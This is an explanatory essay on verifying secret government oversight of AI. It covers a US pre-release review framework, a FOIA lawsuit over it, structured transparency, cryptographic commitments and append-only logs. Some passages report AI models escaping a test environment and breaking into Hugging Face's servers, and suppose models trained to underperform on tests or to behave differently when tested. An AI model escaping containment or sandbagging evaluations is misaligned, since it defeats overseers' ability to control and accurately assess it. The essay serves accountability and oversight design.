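# How outsiders can check secret AI oversight: cleared intermediaries, second audits, cryptographic proof and aggregate reports

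## Why AI oversight is kept secret, and what outsiders cannot check

Governments and specialised institutes now test the most capable AI models, often before release, for abilities that could do serious harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The results can affect when a company releases a model and who may use it. Much of this work is secret. An *oversight body* is an agency, institute or evaluator that examines AI systems and holds information it may not publish. *Outsiders*, such as citizens, journalists, most legislators and other states, have a stake in its conduct but no right to see its secrets. When an oversight body announces that a model has passed its review, outsiders usually have no evidence to check the announcement against. Courts, auditors, arms inspectors and cryptographers have faced similar problems and developed ways to check particular claims about secret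 work without revealing all of it to everyone.

The United States built a secret review system for AI models in the summer of 2026. A lawsuit over the system has since revealed, record by record, what the government will disclose and what it will withhold.

### The American review scheme

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3(a) gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decides whether a model is covered. Section 3(b) gave the agencies the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework.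 Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help to choose those partners.

Under Section 3(c), the executive order creates no mandatory licence, preclearance or permit requirement for new models. A closing clause, standard in executive orders, states that the order gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court.

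The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for Congress, notes that the order does not define its central term. It also says a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. Outsiders would need to see the framework to judge how likely any of these problems is.

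A company deciding whether to volunteer for review knows that the government also has a compulsory power available and has used it. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a directive that led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the bureau relied on an export-control power that had never been used to control access to an AI model. The bureau first restored Mythos 5 only to a limited set of trusted partners, without publishing their names or how it had picked them, and lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the directive came before the classified testing could have started, and asked who would have the final say on whether a model is safe to release.

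The agencies finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August. A White House official acknowledged that the document was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A day later, sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) said that only participating companies would get the details. People briefed at the White House said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covered only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art". Five weeks later, sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting still could not say how a developer should approach the government or who would review the models.

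Secrecy of this kind may discourage companies from joining the scheme. Semafor reported a worry in the industry that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, subject to nine exemptions. On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent a FOIA request to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Treasury, and two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the full text of the framework, its legal authority and the companies taking part. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which government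 and industry share newly found software vulnerabilities.

The offices had produced nothing by the end of the month. In a declaration to the court, Protect Democracy (2026) stated that neither the Treasury nor the Bureau of Industry and Security had acknowledged the request, and that ONCD had not answered an appeal. On 1 September the nonprofit sued in the federal district court in Washington and asked for an injunction to speed up the process. It argued that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so by the time an ordinary lawsuit ended, officials would have applied the framework several times and the answers would be out of date. It asked only for the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The next day, Allen (2026) explained the group's motive in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI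 model release*, writing that this administration had a record of using regulatory power to play companies off against one another and had not earned blind trust. Protect Democracy is a campaigning organisation with a low opinion of the defendants, but the demand had wider support. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen organisations from left and right had signed a letter asking for publication.

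The first release came quickly and ran to 132 pages, with almost all of the text greyed out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages showed little except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

In mid-September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but ONCD refused that one too on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms both the agreement and the refusal. The details below come from *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI incidents and litigation. The article is based on the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted. ONCD, answering for all four offices, found 30 records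 totalling 60 pages and withheld every page.

| Withheld record | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3, 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3, 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information the government has properly classified for national security. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps confidential, here the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information. ONCD reasoned that it applied because ONCD had identified the trusted partners from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence. Exemption 5 covers privileged internal communications, including advice to the president, deliberation before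 a decision, and lawyers' advice.

The claim under Exemption 1 appears to conflict with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been mistaken, someone may have classified the text afterwards, or it may contain classified passages. Bot Mutiny's account of the index does not resolve the discrepancy. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the exemptions.

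The table condenses what American lawyers call a *Vaughn index*, after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court decision. In a FOIA case only the agency has read the documents, so the requester cannot argue that an exemption does not fit, and the judge hears only the agency's description of the evidence. To remedy this, the agency lists and describes each withheld record and gives its legal ground for withholding it. The judge can then ask to read particular documents in private.

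ONCD withheld every record, but outsiders still learned from its index that the framework exists as a finished, dated seven-page text, and that the government was still writing to labs about trusted partners in mid-September. They also learned that the record ONCD offered on the question of legal authority was a draft executive order. But the agency that withholds the records also writes the index, and it can list only what its search finds. ONCD listed nothing described as terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE, although the narrowed request asked for them. Either no such document exists, or the search missed it, or someone read the request narrowly. An index alone therefore cannot establish *completeness*, which means that everything that belongs in a record is in it and is true.

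### Who the testers answer to

Besides the framework, outsiders do not know whether the people who run the tests are free to report what they find. The federal testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Gizmodo. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Kratsios and Cairncross head two of the four offices that Protect Democracy is suing.

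The Associated Press followed on 8 November with *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of taking it in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research, which members of Congress had begun asking about in August.

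The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions, but said in a statement that the president had set up a Super Intelligence Force (he prefers the term "super intelligence" to AI), had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others told ABC News that closeness to the president might bring the centre more standing and more money, which would help given those budget figures. The reports rely on unnamed people, and the critics describe a danger rather than a known event. Still, with publication stopped, outsiders cannot tell whether a finding that reached the White House came out unchanged.

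### Reasons for secrecy, and how far they reach

Some of this secrecy is justified. A benchmark for cyber capabilities consists of tasks such as breaking into a system or writing code that exploits a given flaw. If the NSA published the tasks, attackers could practice on them and foreign services would learn which abilities worry the agency most. Publication would also spoil the test, because a developer could train a model on the questions, or train it to fail just enough of them to score below the threshold. This second argument is weaker when the companies being tested receive details that the public does not.

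The case for secrecy is even clearer for unpatched vulnerabilities. A clearinghouse such as GOLD EAGLE holds descriptions of flaws in software that people still use, and publishing one before the flaw is fixed would help attackers exploit it. This reason for secrecy is temporary, because the danger falls once users have installed the patch.

Companies also have secrets to protect. The Congressional Research Service expected reviewers to ask about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A company that feared leaks would stay out of a voluntary scheme, and some companies negotiate a say over what their outside evaluators may publish. The Service also warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems creates a target for thieves. The same concern applies to any attempt to let outsiders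 check the work, because thieves could steal the details from each additional person or office that holds a copy.

Oversight is also kept secret to encourage candour. Officials write more guardedly when they expect their drafts to be published. An evaluator who doubts a test should say so in writing, but may not if the memo is likely to become public.

Protect Democracy counters with an episode from the same summer. In July, AI models under internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident. The same day two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reconstruction from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. The nonprofit argues that safety research depends on this kind of disclosure, and that evaluators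 now working on the failure cannot find out whether the government's framework tests for it. The comparison is limited, because an account of a past incident gives away less than a live test does. But the episode shows that considerable technical detail about dangerous behaviour can be published within weeks.

The four reasons for secrecy all justify protecting facts: test questions, scores, flaws, customer names, and the contents of a memo. They are much weaker reasons for keeping rules secret. The rules here are the criteria for being a covered model, the steps of a review, who decides, and the grounds for admitting or refusing a trusted partner. The Next Web drew this distinction in August when it reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework was neither classified nor public. An examination board similarly publishes its marking procedure but keeps the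 questions secret.

A threshold is both a rule that decides which models the scheme covers and a fact that a developer could exploit by tuning a model to score just under it. An oversight body may have good reason to keep the number secret, but it has less reason to hide that a threshold exists, who set it, and whether it has changed since the last review.

Secret rules do a different kind of damage from secret facts. Protect Democracy pointed out that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, courts cannot review action they cannot identify, and a company that the government turns away cannot learn why. The public cannot tell whether a decision was made on security grounds or as a favour. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, compared the situation with banking, where outside auditors have to know how the regulator defines a violation. Foreign governments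 do not know the rules either. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with them.

It also matters whether a body hides something's content or its existence. Only the content of the American benchmarks is secret. The order announcing them is public, so anyone can ask who audits them. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. Outsiders then have no entry in an index of withheld records to contest. The legal scholar David Pozen calls a secret shallow when outsiders know that something is being kept from them and deep when they do not. Nearly every method of checking secret work requires a shallow secret, because someone has to know what to ask about.

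### Accountability, transparency and verification

People who object to secret oversight usually ask for accountability. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the most widely used definition of the term in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), where he describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

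Under this definition, an oversight body is always accountable to someone in particular. CAISSI staff who report to a White House office are accountable to that office, which can question them, judge their work and end their careers. Their accountability to the president may well have grown in 2026 while their accountability to Congress and the public shrank.

Transparency is weaker because it requires only that information be available, without a forum or consequences. A body could publish every test result to readers who have no power to act on them. It can also comply with a disclosure law and convey nothing, as with the 132 grey pages.

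Verification is narrower still, which means establishing that a specific claim is true. An outsider with trustworthy start and end dates could verify that officials finished each review within 30 days and still not know whether the reviews were any good. Verification cannot replace a forum, but it can give one facts that don't depend on the agency's word. Without it, a congressional committee can question officials only about the dates, threshold and number of reviews they chose to report.

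### Hash, signature and commitment

Suppose an oversight body scores models out of 100 on a safety test, with a secret pass mark of 70. A model from a well-connected company scores 66, and the body announces that it has passed. No outsider could show that the pass mark had been 70 the week before. Three cryptographic tools, common to most designs for checking secret work, make such a change to the pass mark detectable.

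A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common standard, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same hash, but changing one character produces a hash with no visible relation to the first. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash. The best general method for finding such a pair needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

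A *digital signature* ties a statement to whoever issued it. The body keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. It signs a text with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. The body cannot later deny signing the statement unless it claims that someone stole its key.

A *commitment* is a published string that fixes a secret now without revealing it, and that anyone can check if the body opens it later. With a hash function H, the pass mark works like this:

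1. Before testing begins, the body picks a random number *r* of 256 bits and writes it in front of the pass mark *m*, which is 70.
2. It computes *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means that the second string follows the first.
3. It signs *c*, together with a label saying which test the pass mark belongs to, and publishes both.
4. After testing, it reveals *r* and *m*. Anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with *c*.

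The random number is there because pass marks are easy to guess. If the body hashed only the number 70, an outsider could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which result matched. With *r* in front, the outsider would also have to guess 256 random bits. The length of *r* has to be fixed in advance, or the body could count the 7 as part of the random number and claim a pass mark of 0. With the length fixed, the body could claim a pass mark of 65 only by finding two inputs with the same hash, one ending in 70 and the other in 65.

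If the pass mark has to stay secret for years, the body can open the commitment privately by showing *r* and *m* to a judge or an inspector, who recomputes the string and compares it with the one the public already has. If the two match, the judge or inspector knows that the body is showing the same number it fixed before the tests.

None of this shows whether 70 was a sensible pass mark, or whether the body applied it when the scores came in. The body could also cheat by publishing 101 commitments, one for each possible pass mark, and later opening whichever suited it. A commitment therefore binds the body only if outsiders can see every commitment it has made and tell which test each one applies to.

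## Deciding what must be shown, and to whom

A cryptographic commitment can fix a pass mark, but someone must first decide whether outsiders need to check it and who may see it. People debating secret oversight often skip this step and argue over access to whole documents. *Structured transparency* means arranging the flow of information so that a chosen party learns a chosen fact and as little else as possible.

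Andrew Trask and several co-authors set out the framework in 2020, and some of them later applied it to AI. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, frame the design question as who should be able to know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. The idea draws on the work of Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, who argues that people care more about whether information moves appropriately than whether it moves at all. *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for such arrangements, gives the example of a patient who will happily share a medical record with a doctor but not with an employer. Similarly, a model's test score might properly go to its developer and an inspector, but not to a rival developer.

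### Why it is hard to share part of a secret

Whoever receives information can keep it, use it for something else and pass it on. Trask and his co-authors called this the *copy problem*. AI evaluators face it whenever they test a commercial model through the developer's own interface, because every test question reaches the developer in readable form. The developer may promise not to store the questions, but the evaluator cannot confirm that it doesn't. According to Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, this is why the makers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set. Their caution was reasonable, since a 2024 study cited by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) in *Double Blind Evals* found strong evidence that about half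 of the 31 models it examined had been trained on leaked benchmark questions.

No tool can take knowledge back from someone who has it, but a designer can share an answer drawn from the record instead of the record itself.

An answer is often unconvincing without the record that contains it. This is called the *bundling problem*, and the usual example is a driving licence. A barman needs to know only that a customer is old enough, but a date of birth cut out of the card proves nothing, so the customer shows the whole card. In AI testing, an evaluator needs to know that the model it tested is the one the company later sells. A full description of the version would prove this, but it might also reveal the model's architecture or training methods. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else. Freedom-of-information law uses redaction to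 separate what can be shown from what can't, but redaction may leave too little to prove anything, as Protect Democracy found.

The *edit problem* is that the holder of a record can change it before showing it, and the recipient has no way to tell. An official can lower a pass mark after seeing a score, and a company can submit one version of a model for testing and release another. Bucknall and colleagues see a standing temptation for companies to do this, because the version that sells best may not be the one that does best in an audit. Volkswagen achieved the same effect with a single car. Its software recognised the American emissions test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and let the emission controls underperform at all other times. An AI developer could do this more easily, since it usually knows when a test is under way and controls the system throughout.

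A trusted third party can help with all of these problems. An inspector can read the whole file and confirm one fact without revealing the rest. But the inspector could leak what they read, favour a friend or do the job badly, so someone has to check the inspector. This is called the *recursive enforcement problem*. A government body that tests AI models is already a third party of this kind, so adding an inspector to check the body, and a committee to check the inspector, moves the problem up a level each time.

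### The five parts of the framework

The framework divides a well-designed information flow into five parts. Suppose an oversight body wants to announce how many models failed its cyber test this year without revealing any individual model's result.

*Input privacy* means that whoever processes the information cannot read it. Here, the office that counts the failures never sees a score. Secure multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption and secure enclaves can all provide this. Without it, the counting office holds every company's results and is one more place they could leak from.

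*Output privacy* means that nobody can infer the inputs from the result. If the body reports four failures up to June and five up to July, and everyone knows that only one company submitted a model in between, the body has revealed that the company's model failed. Encrypting the scores during the count would not have prevented this. Differential privacy is the best-known technical protection.

*Input verification* lets the recipient confirm where the information came from, for instance by checking that the laboratory that ran each test signed the score. Without it, the body could count correctly but use invented scores. Signatures don't show whether the body left out other scores, so completeness needs separate evidence.

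*Output verification* lets the recipient confirm that the result follows from the inputs. Zero-knowledge proofs are one way to do this. Without it, the announced total could be wrong even if the scores are genuine and well hidden.

*Flow governance* determines who can change the arrangement. If the body alone controls the software, it can publish a harmless count this year and use the same software next year to give a minister one company's score. Requiring several parties to approve any new use guards against this.

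Not every case needs all five. Privacy and verification also conflict, as Bluemke and colleagues note, because hiding the inputs removes the usual ways of checking them.

Google DeepMind faced this tension in a pilot it announced in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that before then, either the evaluator had to hand over its questions or the company had to hand over its model. In the pilot, the nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each put confidential questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a secure enclave (a sealed-off part of a computer) on Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and Google DeepMind could see neither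 the questions nor the responses. The procedure also covered flow governance, since code ran only after both sides approved it.

Verification was weaker. Trask and colleagues report that replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open components would have taken too much engineering, so nobody could inspect everything that ran. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's own services also signed and checked the report stating which software the enclave was running, so an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would have had to rely partly on Google to find out. The guarantees covered only the participants, and the public had to take their word for what happened.

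### Six claims an oversight body might make

The parts a design needs depend on the claim outsiders want to check. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), a study of laws that make developers disclose their training data, identifies the disclosure and verification that each aim of these laws requires. Where the disclosure and verification don't match, it suggests either obliging companies to reveal more or developing techniques that verify a claim while revealing less.

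What must be shown also depends on who is asking. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) defines a system's transparency to a person as the degree to which it can answer the questions that person's role entitles them to ask. The paper applies this idea to a municipality's AI recruitment tool, where a rejected candidate asks why they were rejected and an auditor asks whether all candidates were treated equally. Similarly, a developer turned away by an AI testing body might ask for the reason, while a legislator who funds that body might ask whether it treats all developers equally.

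In the table, a fact is something that did or did not happen, a computation follows from facts by a fixed rule, and a judgement requires someone to weigh considerations when no rule settles the answer.

| Claim | Who needs to know | The least they must learn | What stays secret | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We tested every qualifying model" | Legislators, the public, other states | That the list of qualifying models and the list of tested models match | Names of unreleased models, test questions, scores | Fact |
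| "We fixed the threshold beforehand" | Tested companies, courts, the public | That the threshold has not changed since before the first test | The threshold itself | Fact |
| "We treated all firms alike" | Firms that the body refused, courts, legislators | That the same rule produced every decision | Each firm's application and results | Computation if the rule is exact, otherwise judgement |
| "This model passed" | Customers, other states, the public | That the version on sale met the threshold on the agreed test | Questions, exact score, model weights | Computation |
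| "There were this many incidents" | Legislators, researchers, the public | A total or a range | Who reported what, and technical details | Computation |
| "Nobody leaked" | Companies and states that share secrets with the body | That an independent search found no sign of a leak | Staff names, security measures | Fact |

Checking the first claim requires two lists, and the oversight body usually writes both, so an outsider needs an independent source for the list of qualifying models. Developers' release announcements would help, but they would omit any model that a company uses only internally. In the American scheme, outsiders cannot start this check because, as Conner points out, the government has not published which models the framework covers.

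Equal treatment is easy to check if the rule is, for example, that every applicant with a certain security certificate becomes a trusted partner. A cryptographic proof could then show that the body applied the rule to everyone. If the rule is that partners must be "trustworthy", two firms with similar files may get different answers for good or bad reasons, and someone has to read the files to find out which.

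A customer relying on a claim that a model passed also has to know that the model answering their questions is the one the body tested. Bluemke and colleagues propose a trusted registry of models, audits and findings that users could check the model they receive against.

The incident total includes only incidents that someone reported and the body recorded. If it halves from one year to the next, the models may have become safer, or companies may have stopped reporting.

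Nobody can fully prove that no leak occurred, because copying a file leaves the original in place. An inspector can confirm that the access records contain nothing suspicious, and an honest body would make that narrower claim instead of saying there was no leak.

### Why judgements need a person

Many outsiders will care most about whether the risk of releasing a model was acceptable, which is not among the claims in the table. Neither a proof that a model scored at least 70 nor a commitment to that pass mark can establish that 70 was the right pass mark. That depends on how likely a model with such a score is to help an attacker, how much damage the attack would do, and how much of that danger is worth accepting for the model's benefits. Two honest reviewers can read the same file and disagree on these questions, and a program would find no error in either reviewer's work.

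Software can check a statement only after someone has specified what would make it true. To make "acceptable" checkable, an engineer will replace it with something like "scored at least 70", and the software then checks only the score. Murphy and Shrishak (2026), in *Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe the same substitution in privacy engineering, where designers reduced privacy to confidentiality because they could define confidentiality mathematically. One of their cases is Apple's plan to detect images of child sexual abuse partly on users' devices. The system met Apple's specification, but the specification did not account for a government using the system against political opponents. Apple abandoned the plan after outside critics objected. Proof that officials followed a bad rule may also make the rule look more respectable.

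Checking a judgement therefore requires a reviewer who can read the evidence, question the officials and tell them that their reasoning was poor. Technical tools can reduce what the reviewer has to take on trust, for example by showing that an authorised official made the decision before the release date, with a particular set of test results on file. The official also has to record the reasons at the time. In Brännström and colleagues' terms, a question is unanswerable if the system never held the information that would settle it, however skilful the later explanation.

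### Between secrecy and surveillance

Eric Drexler, who gave structured transparency its name, argues in *Security without Dystopia* that it gives societies facing dangerous technologies options besides invasive surveillance and continued vulnerability, because designers can change how monitoring systems collect, filter and use information. A system can limit investigators to a fixed number of queries, show them records only from a certain period, or require several key-holders to approve a sensitive search. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites under agreed limits on how often inspectors came and what they could see, which gave each side some assurance while protecting its other secrets.

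Drexler writes mainly about states watching for threats such as bioterrorism, but the same controls can be applied to the agencies that do the watching. A legislature's inspector might pick forty case files a year from an AI testing agency, all at least six months old, but need a judge's consent to see the test questions. The agency would keep most of its secrets but could not choose which cases the inspector examined. Drexler concedes that large systems of this kind are complex, offer more points of attack as they grow, and would require people to trust their design and operation.

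Critics object that controlled access also makes it easier to justify collecting more data. If a body can promise that nobody will read the raw data, one of the best arguments against gathering it is weaker. *When PETs misbehave* (Balsa and Shvartzshnaider, 2023) considers websites that check visitors' ages. An anonymous credential lets a visitor prove adulthood without giving a name or date of birth, which is far better than uploading a passport. But once the machinery for such checks exists, websites that don't need them gain a reason to demand them, and can still ask for the visitor's name. *The "Privacy" Trap* (Longiaru, Negrón and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that companies can use "privacy-preserving" AI to analyse their workers at scale without touching personal data.

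Trask and his co-authors acknowledged the danger in their original proposal, writing that a malicious company could train an algorithm on people's online activity under perfect encryption and still use what it learned to manipulate them. They called the tools morally agnostic and warned that the people who design an information flow may have very different ideals from the people whose data passes through it.

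The objection has less force when the records concern officials' own decisions, because keeping fuller records of those affects private citizens little. But an AI oversight body may also want users' conversations with a model, for instance to investigate incidents, and it might ask for all of them if software could search them without any human reading them. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider show that this would not be harmless, using the example of software that scans the messages on everyone's phone and alerts the police only when it finds illegal material. The police still learn something about every owner, because they can infer from the absence of an alert that the software found nothing. A designer can limit this danger by deciding what the body may collect before considering how to protect it, and by asking whether the collection would still be defensible if the protection failed.

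## Keeping a record that cannot be changed unnoticed: append-only logs

A body that publishes commitments can still cheat if it controls the list of them. It could delete the commitment to an awkward result, add a backdated one, or give a legislator and a journalist different lists. An *append-only log* is a public record that accepts new entries and lets outsiders detect whether existing ones have been changed or deleted. The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. It takes in billions of entries a year, and its history shows what such a log needs to be useful.

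### The DigiNotar breach

When a browser connects to a bank, it needs evidence that the encryption key it receives is the bank's. A company called a certificate authority provides this evidence by signing a certificate, which states that a particular key belongs to a particular domain name. Browsers trust many authorities, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless authority endangers every site on the web.

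DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation for the Dutch government, established that an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the breach. It had missed a certificate for Google's domains, which someone posted publicly on 28 August. By then attackers had used that certificate for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google from roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran.

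The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not say that the list was complete, because DigiNotar had kept its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled and there was evidence of tampering. Suspicious entries were therefore only weak evidence of what the intruder had done, and a lack of them did not show that nothing had happened. As a result, nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected systems, even a genuine one. An inspector would face the same problem with an oversight body that keeps the only copy of its records on its own computers, whether an intruder or one of the body's own officials had changed the files.

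### How a certificate gets into a log

Work on a remedy began in 2011, after the breach, according to Wikipedia's article *Certificate Transparency*. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) published the design in *RFC 6962*. It adds two roles to those of authority and browser. A *log* is a service that records certificates and lets anyone download them. A *monitor* checks the logs for certificates that a site's owner did not request. Owners can run their own monitor or hire one.

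Andrew Ayer, whose company runs a monitor, sets out the usual procedure in agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025):

1. The authority drafts a "precertificate" containing the details of the certificate it intends to issue.
2. It submits the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed receipt, called a *signed certificate timestamp*.
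4. The authority embeds the receipts in the finished certificate and gives it to the site's owner.
5. A browser that visits the site checks the receipts, and refuses to load the page if there are too few from logs it recognises.

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires a certificate with embedded receipts to have two if it lasts up to 180 days and three if it lasts longer. The receipts must come from at least two different log operators. In the 2013 design, a receipt is only the operator's promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. Websites therefore don't have to wait for the certificate to be added, but someone has to check that the operator kept the promise.

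### The tree and its two proofs

Checking would be easy if every browser downloaded every log, but the logs are far too large. Certificate Transparency instead arranges the entries in a *Merkle tree*, a structure of hashes that condenses any number of entries into one short string. With eight certificates, it looks like this:

```
                    root
               /            \
          h1234              h5678
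         /     \            /     \
      h12       h34      h56       h78
     /   \     /   \    /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4  h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The operator hashes certificate 1 to get h1, certificate 2 to get h2, and so on. It then hashes neighbouring hashes together in pairs, so that h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2) and h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34), until a single hash, the root, remains. The standard puts one marker byte in front of a certificate and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a certificate. Changing one letter of certificate 3 would change h3, h34, h1234 and the root.

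The operator publishes a *signed tree head* at regular intervals. It contains the root, the number of entries and the time, all signed by the operator, and it commits the operator to every entry and to their order.

An *inclusion proof* shows that a given certificate is in the tree. Suppose a browser holds certificate 3 and the signed tree head. The log sends it three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The browser then does the following:

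1. It hashes its own copy of the certificate to get h3.
2. It computes h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4).
3. It computes h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34).
4. It computes H(h1234 ‖ h5678) and compares the result with the signed root.

If the two match, certificate 3 is in the tree. To fake the proof for a missing certificate, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) needs about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes.

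A *consistency proof* shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose a monitor saved the tree head when the log had six certificates, and the log now has eight. The old root was H(h1234 ‖ h56). The log sends h1234, h56 and h78. The monitor recomputes the old root from h1234 and h56 and checks it against the one it saved. It then computes h5678 from h56 and h78, combines it with h1234, and checks the result against the new root. If the operator had altered or deleted any of the first six certificates, one of the two roots would not match. For a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes.

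Neither proof requires the verifier to read the other entries, so both would work just as well if each entry were a commitment to a secret.

### Logs that show different histories

An operator could present a *split view* by keeping two versions of its log. The victims of an attack would see a version that includes a false certificate for their bank, while the bank's monitor would see one without it. Both versions would have valid tree heads and proofs.

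The 2013 standard describes logs as "untrusted" because people who compared roots would catch a cheating operator. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling were less confident in *RFC 9162*, a later version of the standard. They warned that a misbehaving log could get round the checks by showing different people inconsistent views, so users had to treat each log as a trusted third party. Under both versions, two signed tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the operator cheated, but someone has to hold both to see the conflict.

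One remedy is *gossip*, in which browsers and monitors exchange the tree heads they have seen. Laurie and colleagues called it an active area of research and did not define a method. Privacy is one obstacle, because a browser that asks a log about a certificate reveals which site its user is visiting. The people who most need gossip may also be unable to take part, because an attacker who controls their connection can block messages from anyone who has seen the other version.

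The other remedy is to have independent *witnesses* co-sign the tree heads. A witness remembers the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Outsiders ignore any tree head without enough witness signatures, and the number required should always be more than half the number of witnesses. With five witnesses and a requirement of four signatures, two conflicting tree heads would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If two signatures were enough, the operator could show one history to two witnesses and another history to two more, even if every witness behaved honestly.

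Witnessing takes few resources, and a witness needs only hashes. A university, a newspaper and a foreign government could all witness an AI oversight body's log and learn only how many entries it had and when they arrived.

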